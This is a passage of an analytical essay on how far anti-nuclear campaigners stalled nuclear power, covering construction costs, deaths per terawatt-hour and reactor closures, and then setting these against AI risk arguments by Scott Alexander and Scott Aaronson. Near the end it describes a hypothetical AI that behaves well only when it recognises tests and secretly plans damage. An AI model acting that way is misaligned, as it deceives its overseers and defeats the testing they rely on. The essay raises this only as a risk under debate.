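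Poor productivity was a large part of the problem. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data. According to Van Doren's summary in *Nuclear Power*, costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas most technologies get cheaper as companies build more of them. Van Doren attributes the increase to a decline in "materials deployment productivity", meaning builders needed more and more labour to put the same amount of steel and concrete in place.

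Pielke reports from the same study that 72 percent of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs. These include the work of meeting new safety requirements, but also ordinary engineering and supervision, which would grow on any badly run site, so the figure is not the share caused by regulation. The study links indirect costs to falling labour productivity, which Pielke attributes only partly to design changes that the NRC ordered.

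American builders also had little chance to learn from repetition. Four manufacturers sold dozens of different designs to many separate utilities, so almost every plant was the first of its kind. But standard designs would not have solved everything. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later plants built to an existing American design cost more than the first one. Changing rules or differences between building sites could explain this.

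The failures at Vogtle were mostly managerial. The builders began before the engineering was ready, suppliers delivered modules late and incomplete, and between 40 and 80 percent of some components failed their tests. The workers were also inexperienced, because nobody in America had started building a reactor for about 30 years. Whoever caused the original stall is therefore partly responsible for the later overruns.

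Gas and solar power explain the lack of a revival better than they explain the stall itself. AI Impacts cites estimates of $129 to $198 for a megawatt-hour from a new American nuclear plant and $44 to $73 from a gas plant. The economist John Quiggin, replying to Andreessen's manifesto in October 2023, called nuclear power "a dead duck" and pointed out that the solar capacity the world was adding each year almost equaled the total capacity of its reactors. But he accepts that the case for reactors made sense in the late 1990s, when wind and solar were prohibitively expensive. The utilities that gave up on nuclear power in 1975 had neither solar power nor today's cheap gas as an alternative.

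### What reactors cost in other countries

If high costs are built into nuclear technology, campaigners are much less to blame. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) tested this in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* by collecting overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. Earlier studies had mostly covered the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. Lovering and her colleagues found that costs had risen much less in many countries than in America and had fallen in some places and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which wants cheap nuclear power to displace fossil fuels.

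Pielke's summary of their figures for three countries, with construction times, is as follows.

| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt (2010 dollars) | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 in the 1960s; up to nearly $11,000 after Three Mile Island | 40–60 months, later 150–200 |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 for reactors begun through the late 1970s; $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s | about 48 months on average |
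| South Korea | about $3,500 for the first reactor (begun 1972); $1,690 at the lowest (1997); $1,762–2,061 for the latest (2008–2013) | about 50–58 months, later 72–79 |

Koomey and colleagues thought serious researchers should not rely on this work. They objected most to the use of overnight costs, which exclude the interest that accumulates during a long construction. They also thought it misleading to include the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, whose costs fell for reasons that have little to do with modern plants. The French figures came from a national audit that left out €33 billion of a €106 billion total. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them independently. Koomey and colleagues added that costs in the modern era had fallen only in South Korea, so the study's own data contradicted its conclusion.

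Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had conflated several things, including trends in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs. The critics had also complained that the data were secret, and the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.

Koomey and colleagues are right about interest and South Korea, but they are less persuasive when they treat almost every cost increase as the same kind of evidence. A doubling and a tenfold rise are both "escalation", but a country whose costs double may keep building reactors. The starting point for the American rise is also uncertain. If the figures for turnkey plants are the prices utilities paid, they leave out more than a billion dollars of manufacturers' losses, and the actual increase was smaller than it looks.

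France is the most useful comparison, because campaigners there protested and mostly lost. The government announced its reactor programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and one national utility ran every plant. The utility built its standard 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and France eventually got about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. But the cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of 2.4 between 1974 and 1990, according to The New Atlantis. Costs jumped when the utility moved to new, more complicated designs.

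France therefore shows that costs can rise a good deal even when campaigners have little power, though they rose less there than in America. We can't attribute that difference to American campaigners alone, because France also had a single utility and a much more uniform set of reactors.

South Korea went further in the same direction. From 1984 it built one design repeatedly, and the company that owned the plants also designed and built them. China has since reported an even larger fall in cost, from about $5,180 per kilowatt for its first commercial plant to about $1,300 for recent ones. Researchers whom Pielke cites attribute this mainly to Chinese-made parts, which cost about half as much as imports. If the Korean and Chinese figures are even roughly right, reactors don't have to become more expensive with every generation.

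The timing of the change is harder to interpret. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that costs in seven countries stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. The anti-nuclear-power movement took shape in those years, which fits the critics' account. But utilities were also moving from small reactors to much larger ones, and many of the early American plants had been sold for less than they cost to build.

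### Did over-regulation kill nuclear power?

"Over-regulation killed nuclear power" has become a stock example in arguments about AI policy. Critics often object that this claim is misleading because it leaves out the false turnkey prices, the slump in demand, the shortage of capital and the bad management. The New Atlantis similarly objects to how much attention nuclear advocates give to public fear, and describes the industry's decline as "chiefly a story of unfavorable economics and poor regulation".

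The usual reply is that few informed people think regulation was the only cause, but that it was still a very large one. Regulation and economics are also hard to separate. If a new rule delays a plant by three years, the utility pays more interest, and if it then cancels the plant, it can truthfully blame its finances. What stalled the industry is also a separate question from what would revive it. Removing the 1970s rules today would not bring back experienced welders or make gas expensive, but that doesn't show the rules were harmless when officials imposed them.

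Pielke makes a stronger version of this reply. He argues that America's rise in costs must have resulted from policy choices, since other countries avoided it. But he uses "policy" to cover much more than safety rules. His explanations include the supply of domestic parts, the concentration of authority in one state-backed company and the number of competing reactor manufacturers (four in America), in which anti-nuclear campaigners had no say.

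Some of the expense of nuclear power probably comes from the reactors themselves. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* points out that ordinary water-cooled reactors need a large and vigilant staff to keep them cool. Diablo Canyon, a Californian plant with a reputation for careful operation, has more than seven times as many employees and consultants as a fossil-fuel plant of similar output. More lenient regulation would not remove this staffing cost.

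It is therefore fair to say that the anti-nuclear movement was one major cause of nuclear power's stall, but misleading to treat that as the whole history. The claim that the movement stalled nuclear power is even less reliable for judging campaigners, because regulators had their own reasons to add requirements.

### What changed after Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues studied the number of reactors in each country before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Growth in the number of reactors fell immediately, mainly in democracies, and never recovered. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays and found that it was larger in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. According to a preliminary estimate in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*,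 the world built nearly 400 fewer new plants than it would have if earlier trends had continued.

American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear plants a decade before Chernobyl. This doesn't fit the account in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), which concludes from the study that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. The number of working plants kept rising through the 1980s because builders were still finishing old projects. It levelled off when those ran out, soon after Chernobyl, but this would probably have happened without the accident. A projection that extends the earlier growth past 1986 therefore includes many American plants that nobody was going to build, and counts them as lost to Chernobyl. The estimate is more credible for countries that were still starting reactors at the time.

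The second half of the study examines who used the public's fear. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues tracked the votes of individual members of Congress and the donations they received. Members who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. Newspapers that carried many fossil-fuel advertisements began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other papers did. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, although they spoke no more than their colleagues about other public safety issues.

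This gives Ng's claim about oil companies some of the support he left out. Coal interests also pressed Congress in the 1960s to end nuclear subsidies. But the new evidence covers coal miners as well as oil companies, and it begins in 1986, so it can't explain why utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s. It also weakens the comparison with AI safety advocacy, because campaigners are responsible for less of the damage if fossil-fuel companies caused more of it.

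### How much of the stall did campaigners cause?

None of these studies directly measures how much the campaigners contributed to the stall. They won few visible victories in the United States. Local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. Californian voters rejected the campaigners' ballot measure in 1976, but that year the state passed a law against certifying new sites until it had resolved the problems of nuclear waste and fuel reprocessing. State refusals forced the cancellation of only six of the 100 reactors, and some of those refusals were due to weak demand or high costs. AI Impacts concludes that campaigners never defeated nuclear power politically at the national level, even after Three Mile Island.

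Their indirect influence was probably much larger. They won the Calvert Cliffs case, and the rules that followed it affected more reactors than all the state refusals combined. They prolonged hearings, and every month of delay cost the utility interest. Michael McCloskey, in an internal memo to the Sierra Club's board, had named higher costs for the industry as one result of stressing the hazards. AI Impacts could not tell whether the increase in regulation came mainly from such a strategy or from the NRC's own incentives, and said the answer would depend on individual officials' motives.

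The best statistical evidence of political influence comes from a comparison between American states. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) tested whether public opinion, state policy and interest groups predict the cost and construction time of power plants. Political conditions in a state were correlated with the cost and construction time of its nuclear plants, but not of its coal plants. If expensive labour or incompetent utilities explained the pattern, coal plants in the same states should have been affected too. The cause could still run the other way, since a reactor that is years late and over budget gives local people a good reason to oppose it.

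Accidents also make it harder to estimate how much the movement slowed nuclear power. Campaigners did not cause the stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island, and the NRC would have tightened its rules after the partial meltdown even without protests. But campaigners had spent a decade teaching the public to expect such an accident, which may have made a milder response politically impossible. The severity of that response mattered a great deal because about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

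The evidence suggests that the anti-nuclear movement was a substantial cause of nuclear power's stall in the United States, but most likely not the main one. Any percentage would be a guess. Weak demand and a shortage of capital would have ended many of the reactor orders of the early 1970s even without the campaigners. The campaigners then helped make the remaining plants slower and more expensive to build, and probably discouraged new ones. No evidence suggests that the country would have built the thousand reactors the AEC forecast if the movement hadn't existed.

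The premise is stronger in parts of Europe. In Italy, 70 to 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. In Germany, a protest against one plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped produce the Green Party, which joined a government that decided on a gradual phase-out. Angela Merkel reversed that decision, but after Fukushima and mass protests she decided to close the reactors after all. Accidents gave the campaigners their opportunity in both countries, but construction costs can't explain why voters and politicians shut down plants that were already working.

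## How much harm did the missing reactors do?

The harm from not building a reactor depends on what, if anything, replaced it. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, even counting nuclear accidents, so the critics are right that replacing reactors with coal did net harm. The size of the harm is much less certain. It was perhaps a tenth as large where gas replaced nuclear power, and there may have been none where nobody needed the electricity.

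### Deaths per unit of electricity

Researchers compare power sources by deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 TWh a year (1 GW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours).

Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity generation and health*, found that the health burden was greatest for lignite (brown coal), hard coal and oil, much lower for gas, and lower still for nuclear power. Their rates cover each fuel from extraction to waste disposal, including accidents. The rates assume European plants and standards, according to Our World in Data. Long-term effects of exposure account for 88 to 99 percent of the deaths.

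The table applies those rates to one reactor's annual output. The rates and emission figures come from *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013), which averages the rates for lignite and hard coal.

| Source of 7.9 TWh | Deaths per TWh (95% range) | Deaths per year | Greenhouse gases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.7 (7.2–114) | 226 (56–900) | 8.2 million tonnes |
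| Gas | 2.8 (0.7–11.2) | 22 (6–88) | 4.7 million tonnes |
| Nuclear | 0.07 (no range given) | 0.6 | 0.5 million tonnes |

A coal plant that replaces a missing reactor therefore causes about 225 deaths a year, and a gas plant about 22. The true rate for either fuel could be four times higher or lower, so the two ranges overlap.

Coal's death rate also depends on location. Kharecha and Hansen use 77 deaths per TWh for Chinese coal, which would mean about 600 deaths a year. Some tables list American coal at only about 15 per TWh, or roughly 120 deaths a year. Reactors in the mid-1970s ran much less than 90 percent of the time, and at 60 percent, every figure in the table falls by a third.

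Newer comparisons often aren't independent of this one. An article on the safety of energy sources, carried by Writing Partners, still takes its rates for coal, oil and gas from the 2007 paper and warns that the worldwide averages are probably higher. Economists' estimates of what happened after Germany closed reactors are a better check.

### What happened when reactors closed

Germany had seventeen working reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It took eight of them offline almost at once and had closed two more by 2017. The government acted under political pressure, after protests by an estimated 250,000 people, and not because the plants had become unprofitable, so changes in German electricity after 2011 are easier to attribute to the closures.

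*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records of demand, fuel prices, weather and power plant output, to predict what each plant would have produced in each hour with and without the closures. The phase-out reduced nuclear output by an average of 53 TWh a year. Hard coal plants made up 28.5 TWh of this and gas plants 8.3 TWh, and net imports rose by 10.2 TWh.

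The switch added about 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and caused more than 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. Hard coal caused roughly 80 percent of the deaths, or about 31 per TWh, which is close to the older European rate.

The economists also used readings from pollution monitors near the plants to estimate the damage, and got a figure about half as large. They preferred the higher figure, partly because the monitor-based estimate included only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5 percent of Germans, and covered fewer pollutants.

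The working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The published 2022 version lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, so the 1,100 deaths may also be too high. The main finding did not change. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that the published study extended the data to 2019 and that coal and imports still filled most of the gap, even after allowing for the extra renewable power that the phase-out encouraged.

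Other estimates for Germany vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, concludes that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of emissions. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, attributes 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of emissions to the phase-out by March 2026. Both imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes, and Jarvis and colleagues' working paper implies about 30. The estimates therefore differ mainly over how much fossil fuel the reactors would have displaced, and much less over how deadly the smoke is.

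In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants for several years. Coal plants in the region replaced almost all of the lost electricity, according to climatechange.ie. The Paradise plant in Kentucky supplied almost a quarter of the extra coal power, and particle concentrations in the air around it rose 27 percent over the next 18 months.

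Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, used this shift to study newborns. Average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the places with the most added pollution, according to Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns*. Birth weight did not change near plants that had kept their output the same, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, which makes a regional trend, such as a recession, a less likely explanation for the drop. The study measured birth weight, which predicts later illness, but did not estimate deaths. The shutdowns followed closer scrutiny by regulators after Three Mile Island, and campaigners did not close the plants directly.

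Some opponents of nuclear power claim instead that infant health improves after a reactor closes. CounterPunch's *Closing Nuclear Reactors Means Big Improvements in Local Infant Health* (2025) compares infant deaths before and after several closures. In the Michigan county around the Palisades reactor, 15 infants died in the last five years of operation and four in the next two and a half. The earlier rate would give seven or eight deaths in the later period, and chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in eight. The article reports larger differences elsewhere, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a closure from the effects of other changes in the county.

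The harm was probably smaller in California, where gas replaced most of the output of the San Onofre nuclear plant. The plant had generated about 8 percent of the state's electricity until it closed unexpectedly in 2012 over safety concerns, according to *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (Davis and Hausman, 2016). Davis and Hausman estimated that gas plants within the state filled most of the gap, at an extra cost of $350 million in the first year.

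Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 9 million tons that year, according to Nuclear Street's *Economic Study Chronicles San Onofre Closing* (2016). Gas plants emit that much when they generate about 15 TWh of electricity. At the European death rate per TWh, generating that much from gas would kill roughly 40 people a year, and generating it from coal would kill more than 400.

Campaigners were only partly responsible for the loss of the San Onofre nuclear plant. One reactor was down for maintenance and the other was shut because of a radioactive leak, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Closure of San Onofre Nuclear Power Plant Increased Emissions in California*. The owner retired both in June 2013 after long opposition, which may have prevented a restart.

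In Japan the harm came partly from people using less electricity. After Fukushima the country's nuclear plants stopped operating, utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and prices rose. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that households then cut their energy use and that more people died during very cold weather as a result. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), also reported that more people had died because of the higher prices than from the accident itself. The published abstract omits that comparison, so it is safer to rely only on the cold-weather finding.

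### What would have replaced the missing reactors?

In the best-known global estimate, Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. The death rates are uncertain enough that the true number of prevented deaths could be about a quarter of that estimate or, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*, above 7.5 million.

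These are deaths that existing reactors prevented, but critics of the anti-nuclear movement need the number of deaths that the missing reactors would have prevented. The two numbers are related only if the missing reactors would have replaced the same fuels as the existing ones did.

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran more than 65 percent of the time and that gas would have replaced the rest, which came to about 95 percent coal. They defended this by pointing out that most reactors opened before 1990, while efficient gas plants that could run around the clock only became available in the early 1990s. That argument is good for the 1970s and 1980s but weaker for later decades, and the choice of fuel greatly affects the estimate. In their projections for 2010 to 2050, nuclear power would prevent 4.4 to 7 million deaths if the alternative were all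 coal, and 420,000 to 680,000 if it were all gas.

Kharecha and Hansen (2013) replied to a critique by Sovacool and colleagues in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*. They denied singling out the worst estimates for coal or treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. They are right that they reported a range around every average. But assuming that only fossil fuels could have replaced reactors still raises their estimates of prevented deaths and emissions if some of the electricity would have come from other sources, or if people would have used less.

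Americans may well have used less electricity instead of replacing the reactors that utilities cancelled. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to about half of those cancellations. Where the forecast was right, the cancelled reactor would mostly have produced electricity that nobody wanted, so no coal plant had to replace it. Finishing the reactor anyway might have let an old coal plant close, which would have saved lives, but utilities rarely build a new plant for that reason.

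The power sources that replace nuclear have also become cleaner over time. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) argues that Germany can now rely on solar and wind power, with gas turbines, batteries and imports for dark, windless periods, because reactors have become more expensive while renewables have become cheaper. But *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality* modelled every generating unit on the American grid and found that removing nuclear power today, without building anything new, would still mean burning more coal, gas and oil.

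Cost makes it harder to compare closed reactors with reactors that were never built. The closure studies deal with reactors that were already paid for. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that a German reactor cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, so closing one meant losing cheap electricity. Building a new reactor would have cost billions of dollars, which its owner would have had to recover from customers. If higher bills lead people to heat their homes less, as they did in Japan, then an expensive reactor can cause deaths just as an expensive substitute can.

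The new Vogtle reactors cost about $17.5 billion each. If such a reactor runs like the one in the table and displaces coal, the deaths it prevents are worth about $1.8 billion a year, at the $7.9 million per life that Jarvis and colleagues use. That benefit alone would repay the construction cost in about ten years, compared with about a century if the reactor displaces gas. An expensive reactor is therefore easy to justify on health grounds if it replaces coal, but needs a different justification if it replaces gas. The calculation ignores climate damage and the value of the electricity, both of which favour the reactor.

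### What the three accidents did

Campaigners warned that reactor cores would melt, and cores did melt at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Their fears about how many people would die are harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to count the deaths.

| Accident | Deaths that researchers attribute with confidence | Disputed or indirect deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | none | none detected in a 20-year health study |
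| Chernobyl, 1986 | 43 by 2006 | from 160 at most to tens of thousands |
| Fukushima, 2011 | none from radiation by 2013 | about 1,600 from the evacuation |

Kharecha and Hansen's figure of 43 Chernobyl deaths comes from the United Nations committee that studies the effects of radiation. The dead were 28 plant workers and emergency responders and 15 people with thyroid cancer, out of about 6,000 diagnosed cases. Tables of energy accidents sometimes give a lower number. Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French association, lists 31 deaths for nuclear power because it counts only people who died within two months. That cutoff leaves out nearly all cancer deaths, though it is reasonable for counting the victims of a burst dam.

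The highest estimates for Chernobyl depend on the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that every dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If 100 million people each receive a dose that adds a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer, the model predicts 10,000 deaths. No survey could detect these among the many millions of cancer deaths that group would have anyway, so the failure to detect them is weak evidence that they didn't happen. Kharecha and Hansen doubt that the model holds at such low doses. They used a death rate that relies on it to calculate that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths worldwide from 1971 to 2009, but thought the true figure might be a hundred times lower.

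A smaller or slower evacuation at Fukushima might have killed fewer people. But officials will evacuate people after any large release of radiation, so a fair count of the harm reactors do should include deaths from evacuations.

Reactors are less deadly than coal even on the higher estimates of Chernobyl's toll. Suppose that Chernobyl eventually kills 50,000 people, and that the world's roughly 440 reactors all resemble the one in the first table. There would have to be another Chernobyl every six months to cancel out the lives saved by using reactors instead of coal, or one every five years to cancel out those saved by using them instead of gas. Since the 1950s, there has been one accident whose toll might be that high. Campaigners were reasonable to fear a meltdown, but they mistakenly gave it more weight than the certain harm from coal.

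But three accidents are a small sample, and the average toll of rare events depends heavily on the worst one. A worse accident than Chernobyl, near a large city, would raise the average, and a long run without accidents in newer reactors would lower it. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, notes that its results apply to the existing fleet, which is mostly older designs. It also warns that attention to nuclear accidents may hide the much larger toll of air pollution, and calls for a careful comparison of the two.

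### Harms that the death rates leave out

Death counts don't include all the damage that accidents do. One estimate that Jarvis and colleagues cite puts the cost of Fukushima at $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years, and most of it will fall on Japanese society rather than the plant's owner.

Closing reactors reduces the risk of an accident, which partly offsets the harm from extra pollution. At a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, Germany's phase-out would break even if it removed about a 1 percent annual chance of an accident as expensive as Fukushima. But two accidents on that scale in roughly 40 years, among roughly 440 reactors, imply a risk of only about 0.1 percent a year for the ten reactors Germany had closed by 2017. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out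 worthwhile.

Harm from waste and weapons is harder to include. Nobody can say how well future generations will look after spent fuel. Kharecha and Hansen left out deaths from the spread of weapons-grade material because the uncertainty was too great for a meaningful estimate. Any estimate of net harm therefore holds only if civilian reactors do not contribute to a nuclear war. More reactors would probably have added little to that risk in America, which already had thousands of warheads, but might have added more in countries without nuclear weapons.

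The death rates also exclude the effects of climate change and all non-fatal illness, which makes fossil fuels look safer than they are. Serious illnesses outnumber deaths by about ten to one for fossil fuels and three to one for nuclear power, according to Kharecha and Hansen. For coal, these omissions probably matter more than the omitted harm from nuclear waste, unless storage fails badly.

### A defensible range

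A rough estimate for the United States starts with the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982. Suppose that half of them were unnecessary because demand was weak, and that the other half would each have produced 7.9 TWh a year for 30 years. If coal plants produced that electricity instead, they killed about 340,000 people. If gas plants did, they killed about 32,000. Coal was dominant in the 1980s and gas became more important later, so the answer probably lies between the two.

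A defensible range is therefore tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand American deaths, though uncertainty in the death rates could widen it in either direction. The estimate leaves out reactors that utilities would have ordered later under more favorable conditions. It also assumes that all fifty would have been finished and run well, which was true of few American projects of that period.

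The worldwide figure is larger but relies on weaker evidence. Reason's preliminary estimate is that nearly 400 plants were missing after Chernobyl. If that shortfall grew steadily over 35 years, replacing the reactors with coal plants that had European death rates would have killed about 1.6 million people, and replacing them with gas plants about 150,000. The estimate counts many American plants that nobody was going to build, so even the coal figure is probably too high unless the coal was much dirtier than Europe's. Andrew Ng's "millions of premature deaths" is possible, but only with assumptions that favour his case at nearly every step.

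The missing reactors worsened climate change, but by less than some critics imply. The same 400 plants, replacing coal, would have prevented about 54 billion tonnes of emissions, equal to two years of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in the 2000s. The fifty American reactors would have prevented 6 to 12 billion tonnes over 30 years. The world would still be warming quickly if all these reactors had opened, although Scott Aaronson blamed the campaigners for today's climate catastrophe.

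Campaigners are responsible for only part of these totals. If they caused a quarter of the American shortfall, a figure chosen for illustration, their share would be about 8,000 to 85,000 deaths over 30 years. That would still be far more than American reactors have killed, and probably more than Chernobyl has. In Germany they deserve a larger share of the blame, because they helped close reactors that were already running.

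## Is the danger from AI the same kind of danger as a reactor accident?

Anti-nuclear campaigners gave more weight to rare reactor accidents than to the steady harm from coal, and the death tolls suggest that this was a mistake. The same criticism applies to AI safety advocates only if an AI disaster would also be limited. The worst reactor accident killed between a few dozen and tens of thousands of people, whereas safety advocates fear an AI accident that nobody would survive. That is a different kind of danger, but the difference matters only if the chance of such an accident is more than negligible, and there is much less evidence about that than about the risk from reactors.

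### Alexander's reply to Aaronson

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Aaronson in 2023 with the post *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He accepts the nuclear history completely and adds two examples. He thinks ethics boards for medical research, in trying to prevent a handful of deaths, have caused hundreds of thousands by delaying treatments. He also blames homelessness and high rents on the many reviews that new housing must pass. He doesn't think he and Aaronson really disagree, since Aaronson was mostly arguing against people who would ban chatbots for spreading misinformation.

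Alexander first objects to judging AI only by its reference class, the past technologies that people feared too much. He defends the inside view, which means judging a case by its own particulars. In his example, Osama bin Laden opens a laboratory to make a supervirus and protests that exaggerated fear of progress has killed far more people than progress has. People can reject this defense because they can see who he is and what he is making.

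Alexander worries about how AI might fail. Other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways, he writes, and an AI that simply exploded would be no worse than a faulty aeroplane or nuclear plant. He fears an AI that pretends to work well, waits, and plans how to do the most damage before anyone notices. It would also be smarter than the people checking it, and there might be millions of copies before anyone realised they were all faulty.

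If Alexander is right, the usual methods of safety engineering would not be enough. Engineers can test a thousand relief valves, work out how often they stick and install a backup, because a valve works the same way whether or not it is being tested. An AI that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would defeat this method, and more testing would only make people more confident. But the claim that AI systems will behave this way needs its own evidence. By taking the inside view, Alexander can make the claim without proving it.

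### Why a gambler shouldn't stake everything

Alexander admits that opponents of every technology may have a story about why the one they oppose is special. He therefore offers a second argument, which he considers closer to his real objection. It is based on Kelly betting, a rule for deciding how much of your money to risk on a favourable bet.

A gambler has $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin flip that pays even money. She guesses right 75 percent of the time, so every dollar she stakes turns into $1.50 on average. After five days, she will have on average about $7,600 if she stakes everything each day, or $1,002.50 if she stakes one dollar a day.

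The average is misleading because she keeps her money only if she wins every flip. Her chance of winning five in a row is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, so she has about a 76 percent chance of being broke within five days. After fifty days, her chance of having any money left is less than one in a million. The average is still high because, in the unlikely case that she wins every flip, she owns more money than exists in the world.

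Kelly's rule picks the stake that makes her money grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction f of what she has, a win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. With a probability p of winning, her long-run growth rate per flip is

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. For p = 0.75, she should stake half. She then has about $3,050 on average after five days, which means giving up roughly two-thirds of the average gain, but no run of bad luck can take her last dollar.

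Alexander thinks science and technology are a bet of this kind, and a very good one. He lists some bets that went badly, such as leaded petrol, thalidomide and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but society mostly recovered. He writes that going all out on nuclear power might have meant one or two more Chernobyls but saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. A technology that could destroy the world is different because pursuing it stakes everything.

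He ends by imagining that people try ten technologies, each with an even chance of going badly. If the technologies are like nuclear power, a few people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If they are like AI, there is one chance in 1,024 of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies.

### How the argument depends on the chance of ruin

Alexander's last figure follows from the chance of surviving n technologies, which is (1 − e)ⁿ if each has an independent chance e of ruining civilisation. The results for ten technologies are as follows.

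| Chance of ruin from each technology (e) | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 percent (1 in 1,024) |
| 0.01 | 90.4 percent |
| 0.000001 | 99.999 percent |

The post uses the first row, which exaggerates even Alexander's own fears. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has since put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Ten technologies that each had a one-in-five chance of wiping out humanity would leave about an 11 percent chance of survival. But AI is one technology, and a one-in-five risk would leave an 80 percent chance of surviving it.

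Alexander can't mean his rule literally either. He says the first vaccination carried a tiny chance of creating a germ that killed everybody, and he clearly doesn't think anyone should have prevented it. He also agrees with Aaronson that a world where nobody ever tries to build AI would be depressing. In practice, his rule is to avoid a large chance of ruin. Someone who puts the chance of ruin from AI at one in a million can accept all of his mathematics and still want companies to develop it as fast as possible.

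Scott Alexander and Scott Aaronson may disagree only about how large the risk from AI is. Alexander's lower estimate is 20 percent, ten times the risk that Aaronson set as his limit.

### Objections to the staking argument

The inside view, which judges a danger by its particulars, is open to abuse because anyone can use it to exempt their own fear from the track record. Bin Laden's laboratory is an easy example because everybody already agrees about bin Laden. The campaigners of 1974 also cited particulars, such as plutonium and molten cores, and they still misjudged the balance of harm. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* puts AI in a long list with the printing press, railways, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA, and argues that clear standards and cheap procedures have worked best for such technologies. It still calls for independent experts to test and approve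 the more powerful AI systems.

The track record is weaker evidence about extinction than it looks, however. It can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. Nor would a hundred technologies without an extinction prove that the next one is safe. If each had carried a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a perfect record only makes it unlikely that the average risk was above 3 percent. Aaronson would not accept a risk as high as 3 percent. The record is good evidence that people exaggerate ordinary harms, such as accidents and lost jobs, but weak evidence about a rare and total one. It also gives no reason to think that the risk from AI is high.

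A better objection is that some anti-nuclear campaigners also feared the end of civilisation, because they worried that civilian reactors would help more countries and terrorists get nuclear weapons. A campaigner who thought this raised the chance of nuclear war by even 1 percent could have used the same argument against reactors that Alexander uses. His tally of what might have gone wrong includes more accidents like Chernobyl but omits the spread of nuclear weapons.

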